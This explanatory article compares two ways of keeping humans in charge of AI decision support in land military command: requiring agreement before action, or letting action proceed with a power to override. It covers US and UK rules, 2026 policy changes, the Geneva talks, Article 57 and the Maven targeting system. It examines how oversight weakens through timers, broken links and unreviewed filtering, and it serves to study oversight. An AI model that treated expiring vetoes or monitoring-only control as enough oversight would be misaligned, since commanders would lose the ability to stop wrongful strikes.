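# Human agreement and human override in AI-supported military command

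## What is the difference between agreeing to an AI output and being able to override it?

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help commanders and their staffs find targets, pick routes and compare plans. They do this with decision support systems, which are software that informs or recommends a decision that a person or unit then makes. A system's output is anything it passes on for use, such as a detection in a drone image, a ranking, a target nomination or a proposed plan. A military that wants a human in charge of these outputs has two options. It can require concurrence, meaning that a person records agreement with an output before anyone acts on it. Or it can let the action go ahead and give a person override authority, which is the right and the practical ability to stop, change or replace what the system proposes or is doing.

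Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, observes that researchers at first studied military AI mainly in weapons that can find and attack targets without further human intervention, although armed forces also use it in many other ways. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from the debate about the human role in such weapons. They have since spread to headquarters, where they fit less well because they suggest one operator, one weapon and one engagement. In a headquarters, the people who check a recommendation, the person who may approve it and the people who carry it out are often different people of different ranks.

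### How a land headquarters decides

A division commander decides with the help of a staff, whose sections include personnel (G-1), intelligence (G-2), operations (G-3) and logistics (G-4). A US staff plans an operation using the military decisionmaking process. The cover of an older manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, shows the sequence: the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action (candidate plans), analyses and compares them, obtains approval for one, and produces orders. Meanwhile, staff members follow information relevant to their own field and use it in their recommendations, according to a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook for junior leaders.

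The U.S. Army uses a written staff study for problems outside operational planning, and its template separates the roles unusually clearly. The template appears in *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual on staff work. The Army has since issued a newer edition, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2022). An action officer writes up the problem, the options and a recommendation. Each affected section then marks a line CONCUR or NONCONCUR, and its representative initials it. The decisionmaker marks APPROVED, DISAPPROVED or SEE ME in a separate block further down.

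A nonconcurrence, which the Army defines as a recommendation that the decisionmaker reject all or part of a study, does not stop the study by itself. The action officer can change the study to meet the objection, which means sending a finished draft back through the sections, or can attach a memorandum that sets out the objection fairly and argues against it. The commander may then approve the study despite the objection. The commander's silence does not count as approval. If a decision briefing ends without an answer, the manual's script has the briefer ask, "Sir/Ma'am, what is your decision?"

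Once the commander has approved a plan, much less comes back for approval. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* formally defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated ...", but the Army does not want every platoon leader to radio for permission before each decision. It instead uses mission command, which Voss (2019), in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*, describes as empowering subordinates to decide, decentralising execution, and writing orders that leave room for disciplined initiative within the commander's intent (what the operation has to achieve). Practice is less consistent, and in the U.S. Army's posting of the same article, General Stephen Townsend, who then headed the Army's training command, conceded that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere".

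Armies already use both arrangements between humans. A plan needs the commander's approval before anyone carries it out, but a subordinate can act within the commander's intent without waiting for approval, and the commander steps in only if something goes wrong. That freedom depends on competence, trust and shared understanding, which the Army lists among the principles of mission command. The subordinate knows what the commander wants to achieve and can notice when the order no longer fits the situation. Much of the argument about override is about whether software can take the subordinate's place.

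AI decision-support software currently does mostly staff work. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe its role using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making introduced by Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force. In the observe and orient phases, the software sorts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. In the decide phase, it generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action. Such systems date from the 1970s, when developers built them by hand from decision trees; developers now increasingly train them on data using machine learning. Bode sorts the uses into descriptive (organising and presenting data), predictive (finding patterns and estimating what comes next) and prescriptive (advising on a preferred course of action).

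In staff-study terms, descriptive software does some of the G-2's work and prescriptive software does some of the action officer's, but neither can initial the CONCUR line. People still have to judge whether the recommendation is right, permit action on it, and be able to call that action off. A headquarters can assign these jobs to one person or several, or accidentally leave them unassigned.

### Agreeing, authorising, and keeping the power to stop

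Concurrence is a judgement that the output is right, for example that an object is an enemy howitzer, that it stands at the given grid reference, and that attacking it now makes sense. Authorisation is permission to act from someone with the authority to give it, whether or not that person has checked the output. Override authority is a standing power over what happens next, and it requires both the right and the ability to intervene. A commander who has the right to stop a fire mission does not have override authority if the radio is dead, and neither does a technician who can pull out a cable but has no right to.

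People often authorise without agreeing. A commander who approves a study over two nonconcurrences may share the doubts but think that waiting is worse. Probably more often, the commander has no independent view. She approves a strike because her intelligence officer vouches for the target, and she has not looked at the imagery. A commander can also authorise long before there is any output to agree with, by setting the permitted target types, areas, times and confidence thresholds (upstream authorisation). It is just as common for people to agree without having the authority to act. An image analyst can be certain that the object under a camouflage net is a howitzer and have no power to order fire on it.

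The Army's CONCUR line is a weaker safeguard on AI than a rule that forbids anyone to act without concurrence, because a commander can approve over a staff section's objection. A headquarters that adopts such a rule has to decide what happens when the operator refuses and the commander wants to go ahead. If the commander may tell another operator to click the box, the rule requires no more than the commander's authorisation.

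### The default action and the older vocabularies

The simplest way to tell the two designs apart is by what happens if the human does nothing. The action goes ahead if the rules provide only for override, but not if they require concurrence. This outcome, called the default action, depends on how the system behaves rather than on what the screen looks like. A system with an "Approve" button still has an override design if it sends the order when a countdown reaches zero.

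Researchers on aircraft automation make the same distinction. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, while under management by exception it can start an action on its own and the pilot has to object. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and pilots most often cited control as the reason. Preferences shifted towards exception under high time pressure and high workload, and for tasks of low criticality. Substantial numbers also reported that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult, or both, so the power to object was uneven even among professionals in a familiar cockpit. Because the survey recorded stated preferences, it does not show which arrangement leads to better performance. Both arrangements also involve a single person who judges, permits and intervenes,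 whereas a headquarters divides those tasks among several people.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "off the loop" come from the weapons debate. According to Bode, operators in the loop have to authorise the release of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. On the loop, the system can detect targets and fire on them, and the human may have no more than a time-limited veto. Off the loop (other writers prefer "out of the loop"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight. These terms describe where the human step sits, but not what it consists of. The step can be minimal. *Losing control of our humanity*, a paper from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, gives the examples of pressing a button to start an attack and even of programming a weapon for a mission. "In the loop" is therefore broader than concurrence,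 because it includes authorisation by someone who has checked nothing.

The line between agreement and override falls between levels 5 and 6 of a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) proposed for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale runs from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything on its own judgement. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. According to O'Reilly's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to the popular notion that systems were either automated or not, and its inventors never intended it as design guidance.

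A level on the scale is not a specification, even when a policy cites it as one. The scale describes one operator and one computer, and does not cover rank. It also gives a single grade to work that has several stages. Human-factors researchers later proposed grading the stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This suits decision support better, because software can gather and analyse data with no human involved and still wait for approval before anyone fires.

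Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this research to weapons, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) took over his classification with slight changes. At their level L3 a program selects targets and a human must approve before the attack. At L4 the program selects and engages targets under a supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. The list in the ICIP paper gives the human at level 4 only a restricted time to veto. The two wordings look interchangeable, but a veto expires when the attack begins and a power to abort does not. (The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons has its own terms for a similar line, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised.)

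| Vocabulary | Agreement required | Power to override only | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action | No action | Action | Whether the human has looked |
| Human factors | Management by consent | Management by exception | Who holds authority |
| Loops | In the loop | On the loop | What the human step consists of, and earlier processing |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 | Level 6 | Rank, several people, separate stages |
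| Amoroso and Tamburrini | L3 | L4 | Whether the person who approves also agrees |

In arrangements lower on either scale, the human picks from a list of options, and the default is also no action. At the top of both scales, the human has no reliable chance to intervene, and neither agreement nor override describes the arrangement.

### One enemy gun, two designs

In a hypothetical brigade headquarters, the fires cell plans and coordinates artillery and other indirect fire. A drone films a tree line, and a detection model marks a shape in the video as a towed howitzer. The software compares the location with a radar track of recent shelling, puts the gun at the top of its target list, picks a friendly battery within range and drafts a fire order. The brigade commander has already authorised attacks on enemy guns inside a set area. In one version of the cell, the order goes to the battery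 only after an operator agrees to it; in the other, it goes after sixty seconds unless the operator stops it. In both versions, soldiers load and fire the guns, but they receive a location and firing data without the video, so they cannot check the target.

Suppose the operator looks at the video and agrees that the target is good. Under the first design, the order goes out when she marks her agreement, delayed by the time she takes to check. Under the second, she can do nothing and the order goes out when the timer ends. The enemy gun comes under fire either way, but only the first design leaves a record with a name, a time and a statement that the target was good. The second records an expired timer, from which an investigator cannot tell whether the operator agreed, hesitated or wasn't paying attention.

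Now suppose she disagrees because the "barrel" is a drainpipe on a farm trailer. If the cell requires agreement, she can reject the nomination or ignore it, and the battery does not fire. In the override cell, she has to notice the error, decide and press stop within sixty seconds, and the stop has to reach the battery before it fires the first round. After that, she can prevent further rounds but cannot stop a shell already in the air. She may also disagree only in part, for example if the gun is real but the battery that the software chose is about to move. Either cell then needs a way to change the order, because otherwise she could only accept a bad order or block it entirely.

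The results of the two designs differ most when the operator is busy. Suppose the system nominates 100 targets in a day, of which 90 are real guns and 10 are wrong targets. The operator has time to review 80 of them, 72 real guns and 8 wrong targets, and she judges each one correctly. If her agreement is necessary, the 72 real guns come under fire, the 18 she didn't review escape, and no wrong targets are fired on. If she can only override, all 90 real guns come under fire, and so do the 2 wrong targets she didn't review.

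A quicker operator reduces the 18 missed guns and the 2 wrong targets in the same proportion, and if she reviews every nomination, the two designs give identical results. If $p$ is the share of correct nominations, the ratio of missed guns to wrong targets is $p/(1-p)$, here nine to one, however quick she is. So in this simple model, which default is better depends on the software's accuracy and the relative harm of the two errors, while her speed affects only how much the choice matters. The model also assumes that she judges equally well under both designs, which is doubtful. Real operators make mistakes, and the default may affect how carefully they check. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag) could therefore make their judgment differ between the two designs.

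Finally, the link between the operator and the software fails. Where the order needs her agreement, it is not sent, and the cell falls back on voice radio or loses the target. In the override cell, the outcome depends on a choice the designer made in advance. If the software can still reach the battery, the guns fire when the timer runs out, and the operator cannot stop them even though she has the right to. By the definition above, she no longer has override authority. The designer could instead have made the software hold every order while it has no contact with her terminal, so that the default becomes no action. An override design therefore needs a second default for broken links and a way to tell whether a silent operator has been cut off.

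Requiring an operator to agree before an order goes out does not give her the power to stop it afterwards. Suppose she agrees, the order goes out, the link fails, and a minute later an ambulance pulls up beside the enemy gun. She cannot withdraw her agreement. A headquarters that wants operators to have an override as well as a say beforehand has to build both into the system.

### Thousands of outputs behind one recommendation

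A rule that a human must agree to "every AI decision" is hard to interpret in the fires cell. A camera that records thirty frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. The detection model examines them, proposes candidate objects, drops those below a confidence threshold and merges repeated sightings. Other software then ranks what is left, and the operator sees one howitzer. If she had to agree to the model's reading of every frame, at one second each, an hour of video would take her thirty hours.

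Larger systems combine more of these steps. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Vision models detect and track objects, and language software searches text for hostile actors and their intentions. Palantir says users can also write rules that trigger an automatic notification. Whoever writes such a rule decides part of what the staff will hear about, perhaps days before the event.

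The software discards most of these outputs by default, without human review. If the detection model gives a real howitzer a confidence of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, no nomination appears, so the operator has nothing to agree to or override under either design. A headquarters can truthfully report that a human agreed to every target its guns attacked, even though software alone determined which possible targets no human considered. Bode criticizes thinking in loops more generally for concentrating on the tail end of decision-making and drawing attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing and processing data.

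The Army asks more of a human action officer. The U.S. Army template for a staff study requires the officer to list the courses of action screened out, with the criterion each one failed, and to include facts that do not support the recommendation. The manual also advises leaders to consider at least two solutions, because developing only one to save time risks creating more problems. Nobody could read a list of everything a detection model screened out in an hour of video. But a staff could ask for the threshold, the filter rules and a sample of what they removed, which would be closer to a staff study than a recommendation alone.

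A workable rule has to name the output it covers and the person who must agree to that output. People can follow the rule "The targeting officer agrees to each nomination before the fire order leaves the cell", and an inspector can check it. It does not cover the threshold, the notification rule or the ranking. Humans can control those only through upstream authorisation, by someone who sets them before the drone takes off and may never see the howitzer.

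## What do military rules and the law of war require?

Few military rules specify which system outputs need a person's agreement and who must give it. Most call for human judgement, involvement or responsibility in general terms, and the specific ones more often require a way to stop a system than agreement beforehand. The rules also mostly govern weapons, so fewer and vaguer rules cover decision support in a headquarters. The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. It requires armies to check targets before an attack and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be wrong.

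### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the main American text, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The edition of January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (Recent documents refer to a Secretary of War because a presidential order of September 2025 gave the department a second name, the Department of War.)

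The phrase does not itself require human agreement or human override. In a 2018 working paper for UN experts, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement varies between weapons and situations. It added that judgement does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who sets a target type and an area before a mission and does not monitor it afterwards might meet that standard. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said the directive only sets requirements and does not ban any particular weapon.

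Under the definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input once someone has switched it on. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

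| Weapon and use | Human step | Nearest design | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator selects the target or target group | Agreement | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, vehicles or vessels against objects such as missiles | Operator can end the engagement | Override | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, other lethal uses | Operator can end the engagement | Override | Required before development and again before fielding |
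| Autonomous without supervision, lethal uses | Someone sets limits and switches it on | Neither | Required before development and again before fielding |

The Department of Defense therefore permits every design in the table but requires senior approval for some of them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design twice, together with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. A developer can avoid these approvals by having an operator select each target. The exemption for supervised defences covers only attacks on objects, so a supervised gun that fires on people needs the approvals.

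Even the semi-autonomous category does not require concurrence. Under its definition, an operator who clicks on whatever the software ranks first has selected a target. She can also select a group, such as the vehicles in a column, without judging each vehicle, and the definition does not require her to check anything or record her reasons.

The directive does set a default action in one situation. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. The weapon therefore stops if the operator does not respond, but this default applies only when the weapon cannot stay within those limits. Designers must also make clear which actions operators have to take themselves and which the system will take. An operator who believes the system will not act without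 her is more likely to cause a wrongful attack than one who knows it will act when a timer runs out.

### Where decision support falls

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it does not cover a program that ranks targets for a staff, but it is hard to say whether such a program is part of a weapon system when its output goes straight to a gun.

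In the brigade fires cell with an override default, the order to fire goes out after sixty seconds unless the operator stops it. If the software, data link and guns count as one weapon system, that system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, because no person selected the enemy howitzer as the target. Since it attacks the howitzer rather than intercepting its shells, it would need senior approval twice. If only the guns count, they are ordinary artillery with human crews, and the directive does not cover the software that chose the target. Pentagon lawyers may well prefer the first reading, but the text does not clearly require it. An army could therefore find it easier to put an override default into headquarters software than into a robotic gun, even though the resulting strike would be the same.

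*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update instead and attributes the problem to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS is right that the present boundary depends on the hardware rather than the decision. But a kill chain includes maps, message software and databases, and if three senior officials had to approve each change to any of them, they would either delay the changes or stop reading the requests. A narrower rule could cover only software whose output leads to an attack when nobody responds.

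Headquarters software does come under the Department of Defense's five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in 2020 and which are reprinted in the directive. The "responsible" principle calls for personnel to exercise appropriate levels of judgement and care. The "governable" principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This is a form of override, but it concerns systems that malfunction. A detection model that works as its developers intended will still sometimes mark a drainpipe as a gun barrel, and an operator who can shut down the model does not necessarily have a way to reject that one target.

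### What Washington changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new edition, so outsiders can still examine only the 2023 text. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

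The updated directive has to fit the memorandum's policy, which calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as being able to monitor how a system runs and what results from it, and to correct it when necessary. This is closer to human override than to human agreement, because nobody has to agree before the system acts, but it is weaker than the authority to override. An office that reviews strikes the next day and retrains the model has monitored the results and corrected the system, but it could not have stopped the strikes.

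Unlike the directive, the memorandum covers AI throughout national security work, including headquarters software. It also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems within the same 90 days, and that policy is more likely than a weapons directive to contain rules on decision support. In a letter to the Defense Secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego's office (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The senator also worried that a rushed update would shorten testing and curtail human judgement. The 2023 directive addresses testing and judgement for weapons, but it would not necessarily cover the recommendations he asked about.

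The Pentagon has been organising the forces that would use such systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want a new command for unmanned systems to begin operating by October 2027. The Army's plans bear more directly on land command. On 1 October, the acting Army secretary directed the service to speed up fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and reconnaissance by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The developers of those systems will have to choose a default action, whether or not the revised directive is public by then.

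Suppliers have tried to secure a human role through their own terms. Anthropic, whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. It fell out with the Pentagon over this position, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Such a term would let a company outside the chain of command decide where a commander must place a human. The White House responded with a memorandum telling agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or, without the government's knowledge and approval, materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, although they can waive this requirement for up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to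 Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the termination requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The requirement's wording is narrower, because it covers only repeated conduct and does not mention usage terms.

### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and public knowledge of it comes mainly from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and adversaries'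 progress may require fully autonomous systems.

The size of this change depends on what "initiates" means. In both versions of the howitzer example, the software already starts the process by nominating the gun. If the drafters mean only that, what they describe is already largely in place. If they mean that software sends the fire order while a person watches, they are describing management by exception for lethal force. "Monitoring" is also weaker than "supervision" in the 2023 directive, because a person can monitor a system without being able to stop it. The passages Bloomberg quoted do not settle either point.

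Other parts of the doctrine are more cautious. They warn against relying on AI output without human oversight and call for clear ethical guidelines for AI-supported decisions, but provide none. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. US forces are supposed to follow joint doctrine unless a commander judges that circumstances are exceptional, but a chapter about the future contains nothing for them to follow yet. It will probably mainly affect what the services buy and train for.

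The Pentagon's reply was firmer than any of its published rules. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official described present practice and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the official did not define a critical operational decision, and a target nomination may not count as one. The statement also holds only if "AI technologies" excludes older defensive weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which can select and engage incoming missiles by itself under an operator's supervision. And the department can withdraw a press statement more easily than it can amend a directive.

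### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists what a system must have: supervision by human operators, a means to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also write the senior review process into law and set up a repository for failures and near misses.

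This is an override standard, and it is fuller than the directive's because it includes some of what a person needs to intervene. It does not require anyone to agree to an attack in advance. If an attack went ahead after a timer expired, the record-keeping rule would let an investigator see why the software chose the target, but not why the human let the attack proceed. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It made the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that systems work as intended, though the administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

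The text was still a Senate committee proposal. In October the National Law Review noted that the section on a robotics and autonomous systems command was only in the Senate version of the bill and might not reach the final act. At the end of November, Pentagon officials were preparing for the possibility that Congress would not legislate on the new command. Vincent reports that the secretary could then delegate existing powers. The committee's rules on human supervision are not binding until both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it.

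### The nuclear exception

US law comes closest to a firm rule against automatic action on nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use. Under that principle, nothing is launched unless a person acts. A mistaken launch would be so much worse than a missed target that even very accurate software could not justify launching by default.

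The rule still has limits. It is a statement of policy, whereas the Senate committee's draft would flatly prohibit using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Positive action also doesn't require concurrence, since a launch crew authenticates an order and carries it out without judging the target. Software can still influence the decision earlier. The Arms Control Association points out that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

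### Britain and NATO

Britain takes a similar position on conventional weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be real-time human supervision, which is a form of override, or operating limits that someone sets beforehand, which is upstream authorisation. With either, a British weapon could attack a target that nobody had specifically agreed to.

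The ministry's internal rulebook on AI, JSP 936 (2024), covers decision support more clearly than the American directive does, because it applies to AI across defence. Under its rules, defence organisations appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI, and project teams assess ethical risks and plan how people will control a system during its life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The human role in a targeting aid for a brigade headquarters would therefore get some scrutiny even if nobody called the aid a weapon. But JSP 936 sets out a process for making the choice, and a project team could follow it and choose either an agreement design or an override design.

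The choice matters for the Digital Targeting Web, a network that the 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for the ministry to deliver in 2027. It is supposed to link sensors, "deciders" and weapons across the services, so that one unit can find a target and the unit best placed to strike it can do so. The 2022 policy would allow a decider to be either an officer who agrees to each target or one who sets the permitted target types in the morning and watches a screen for the rest of the day.

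NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, apply to every kind of AI. They call for clear human responsibility, appropriate human-machine interaction, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The last of these closely follows the American "governable" principle and has the same weakness. NATO does not require a person to agree to each output.

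However, the alliance has long used a veto among humans in its air operations. National representatives can hold a "red card", which lets them keep their own country's aircraft out of a strike that would break that country's laws or rules of engagement. They do not have to endorse every mission, so a strike goes ahead by default. The veto depends on the representative seeing the planned target early enough, and knowing enough about it, to object, and a software timer does not by itself ensure either.

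### The clause that disappeared in Geneva

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has been drafting a common text. The May 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. Under that description, software that only nominates a target for a person to attack is outside the talks.

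The draft for the session of 31 August to 4 September 2026 apparently contained something close to a concurrence rule, which required a person to check certain military targets identified by AI before a strike. American and Russian negotiators removed it, according to the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, which relayed a Washington Post report. They also removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, a Russian-language account of the same report, describes about fifteen hours of bargaining on the last day, behind closed doors and without civil society observers.

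These accounts all rely on one newspaper investigation. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) notes that the investigation drew on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the newspaper had reviewed. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The accounts also omit the clause's wording, which matters because a duty to check every target would have ruled out defences that react faster than a person can, giving any country that owns them a reason to object. A duty to check only buildings or suspected fighters would have been much easier to accept. The draft was not binding in either case, so the deletion removed a possible future rule and left existing obligations unchanged.

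In November, states considered the experts' work and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines that kill without human control. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. A strict concurrence rule is therefore unlikely to come out of these talks while the United States or Russia opposes it.

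### Checking beforehand and calling it off

The law of war already contains both ideas. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions lists the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

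The duty to verify resembles concurrence in that it falls on particular people, comes before the attack, and concerns whether the target is what they believe it to be. But it does not require anyone to record agreement with each output, and an operator who clicks "agree" without looking does not help anyone meet it. Commanders have long verified targets through other people and through instruments such as radar and aerial photographs. A detection model can be one of these instruments, but lawyers disagree over whether it can be the only one.

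How much checking the law requires depends largely on what "feasible" means. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that it understood the word to mean what is practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. In the fires cell with the timer, the operator has the video on her screen and sixty seconds. If she has one nomination to deal with, she can plainly look at the video, and a commander whose system fires when she hasn't looked would struggle to show that he had done everything feasible. If rockets are falling on the base and an interceptor has four seconds to launch, nobody can check each one. The verification then has to happen earlier, in testing the system and in deciding where and when to switch it on. So the law can require a human check in one situation and not in another, even when the software is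 the same.

The duty to cancel an attack is closer to override, and it applies even when someone has properly agreed to the target. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, which was a legitimate target when the crew set out. A passenger train came onto the bridge during the attack, and at least ten people died. By NATO's account, the train appeared too late for the crew to do anything about the first of two guided bombs. The crew then aimed the second at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train as well. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended no investigation of the incident, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second bomb after seeing the train.

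An army that uses only one of the two designs will therefore have difficulty complying with Article 57. A headquarters that records agreement but gives nobody a way to recall the order has neglected the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. One that relies on a stop button has neglected the duty to verify targets, unless somebody checks them before the timer starts. Neither duty mentions AI or loops, and both apply to decision support as much as to weapons, because they govern the attack and the people who plan it rather than a type of equipment.

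Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack, and Britain declared on ratification that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". This nearly matches the definition of override authority, and it leaves a gap in the duty when the link in the fires cell fails. The operator has seen the ambulance pull up beside the gun, but she can no longer reach the battery, so on the British reading the duty is not hers. The gun crew could stop firing at any moment, but they have only a grid reference, so the ambulance is not apparent to them. Nobody in the cell can carry out the duty, and the responsibility moves back to whoever designed a system in which the person who can see the target cannot stop the guns.

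## What does human approval consist of in land force decision support?

In published descriptions of the American and Israeli targeting systems, people give their agreement at several points between the first detection and the strike. How much they examine before agreeing is harder to establish, and it depends heavily on how many targets the staff has to review.

### Maven, from detection to strike

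The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for targeting, and Palantir is its main contractor. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, shaped the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practise finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking those, assigning them to firing units and firing. The exercises begin with basic simulations and end with live rounds fired at practice targets.

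CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people in the cell use the software to select and strike targets. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around a possible target. Analysts review the model's label for the object. A user can then select the object, and the software proposes and ranks the assets that could hit it, using constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks an asset, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

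| Step | What the software does | The human part |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the imagery | Flags some objects and passes over the rest | Sees nothing of most of what it passes over |
| Labelling an object | Suggests what the object is | Must agree: an analyst reviews the label |
| Choosing a target | Displays detections and may rank them | Must agree: a user selects, and the chain of command approves |
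| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks assets | Must choose, and may take a lower-ranked one |
| Striking | Passes on the order and shows the result | Must order the strike; may intervene afterwards only if the weapon and the link allow it |

The default in this process is no action, so Maven as published is an agreement design. It is unclear who must approve a strike. Probasco describes a request that goes up the chain of command first, but in the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user picks a weapon and orders the strike. The demonstrations may leave out the approval step. Maven can tailor each user's screen to their role and clearance, so a unit could presumably show the strike button only to people with the authority to fire. This would control who can authorise a strike, but would not ensure that they had looked at the imagery.

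The analyst's review of the label matters because the models make many mistakes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. Soldiers in the corps told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. They presumably noticed because they were still comparing the labels with the pictures.

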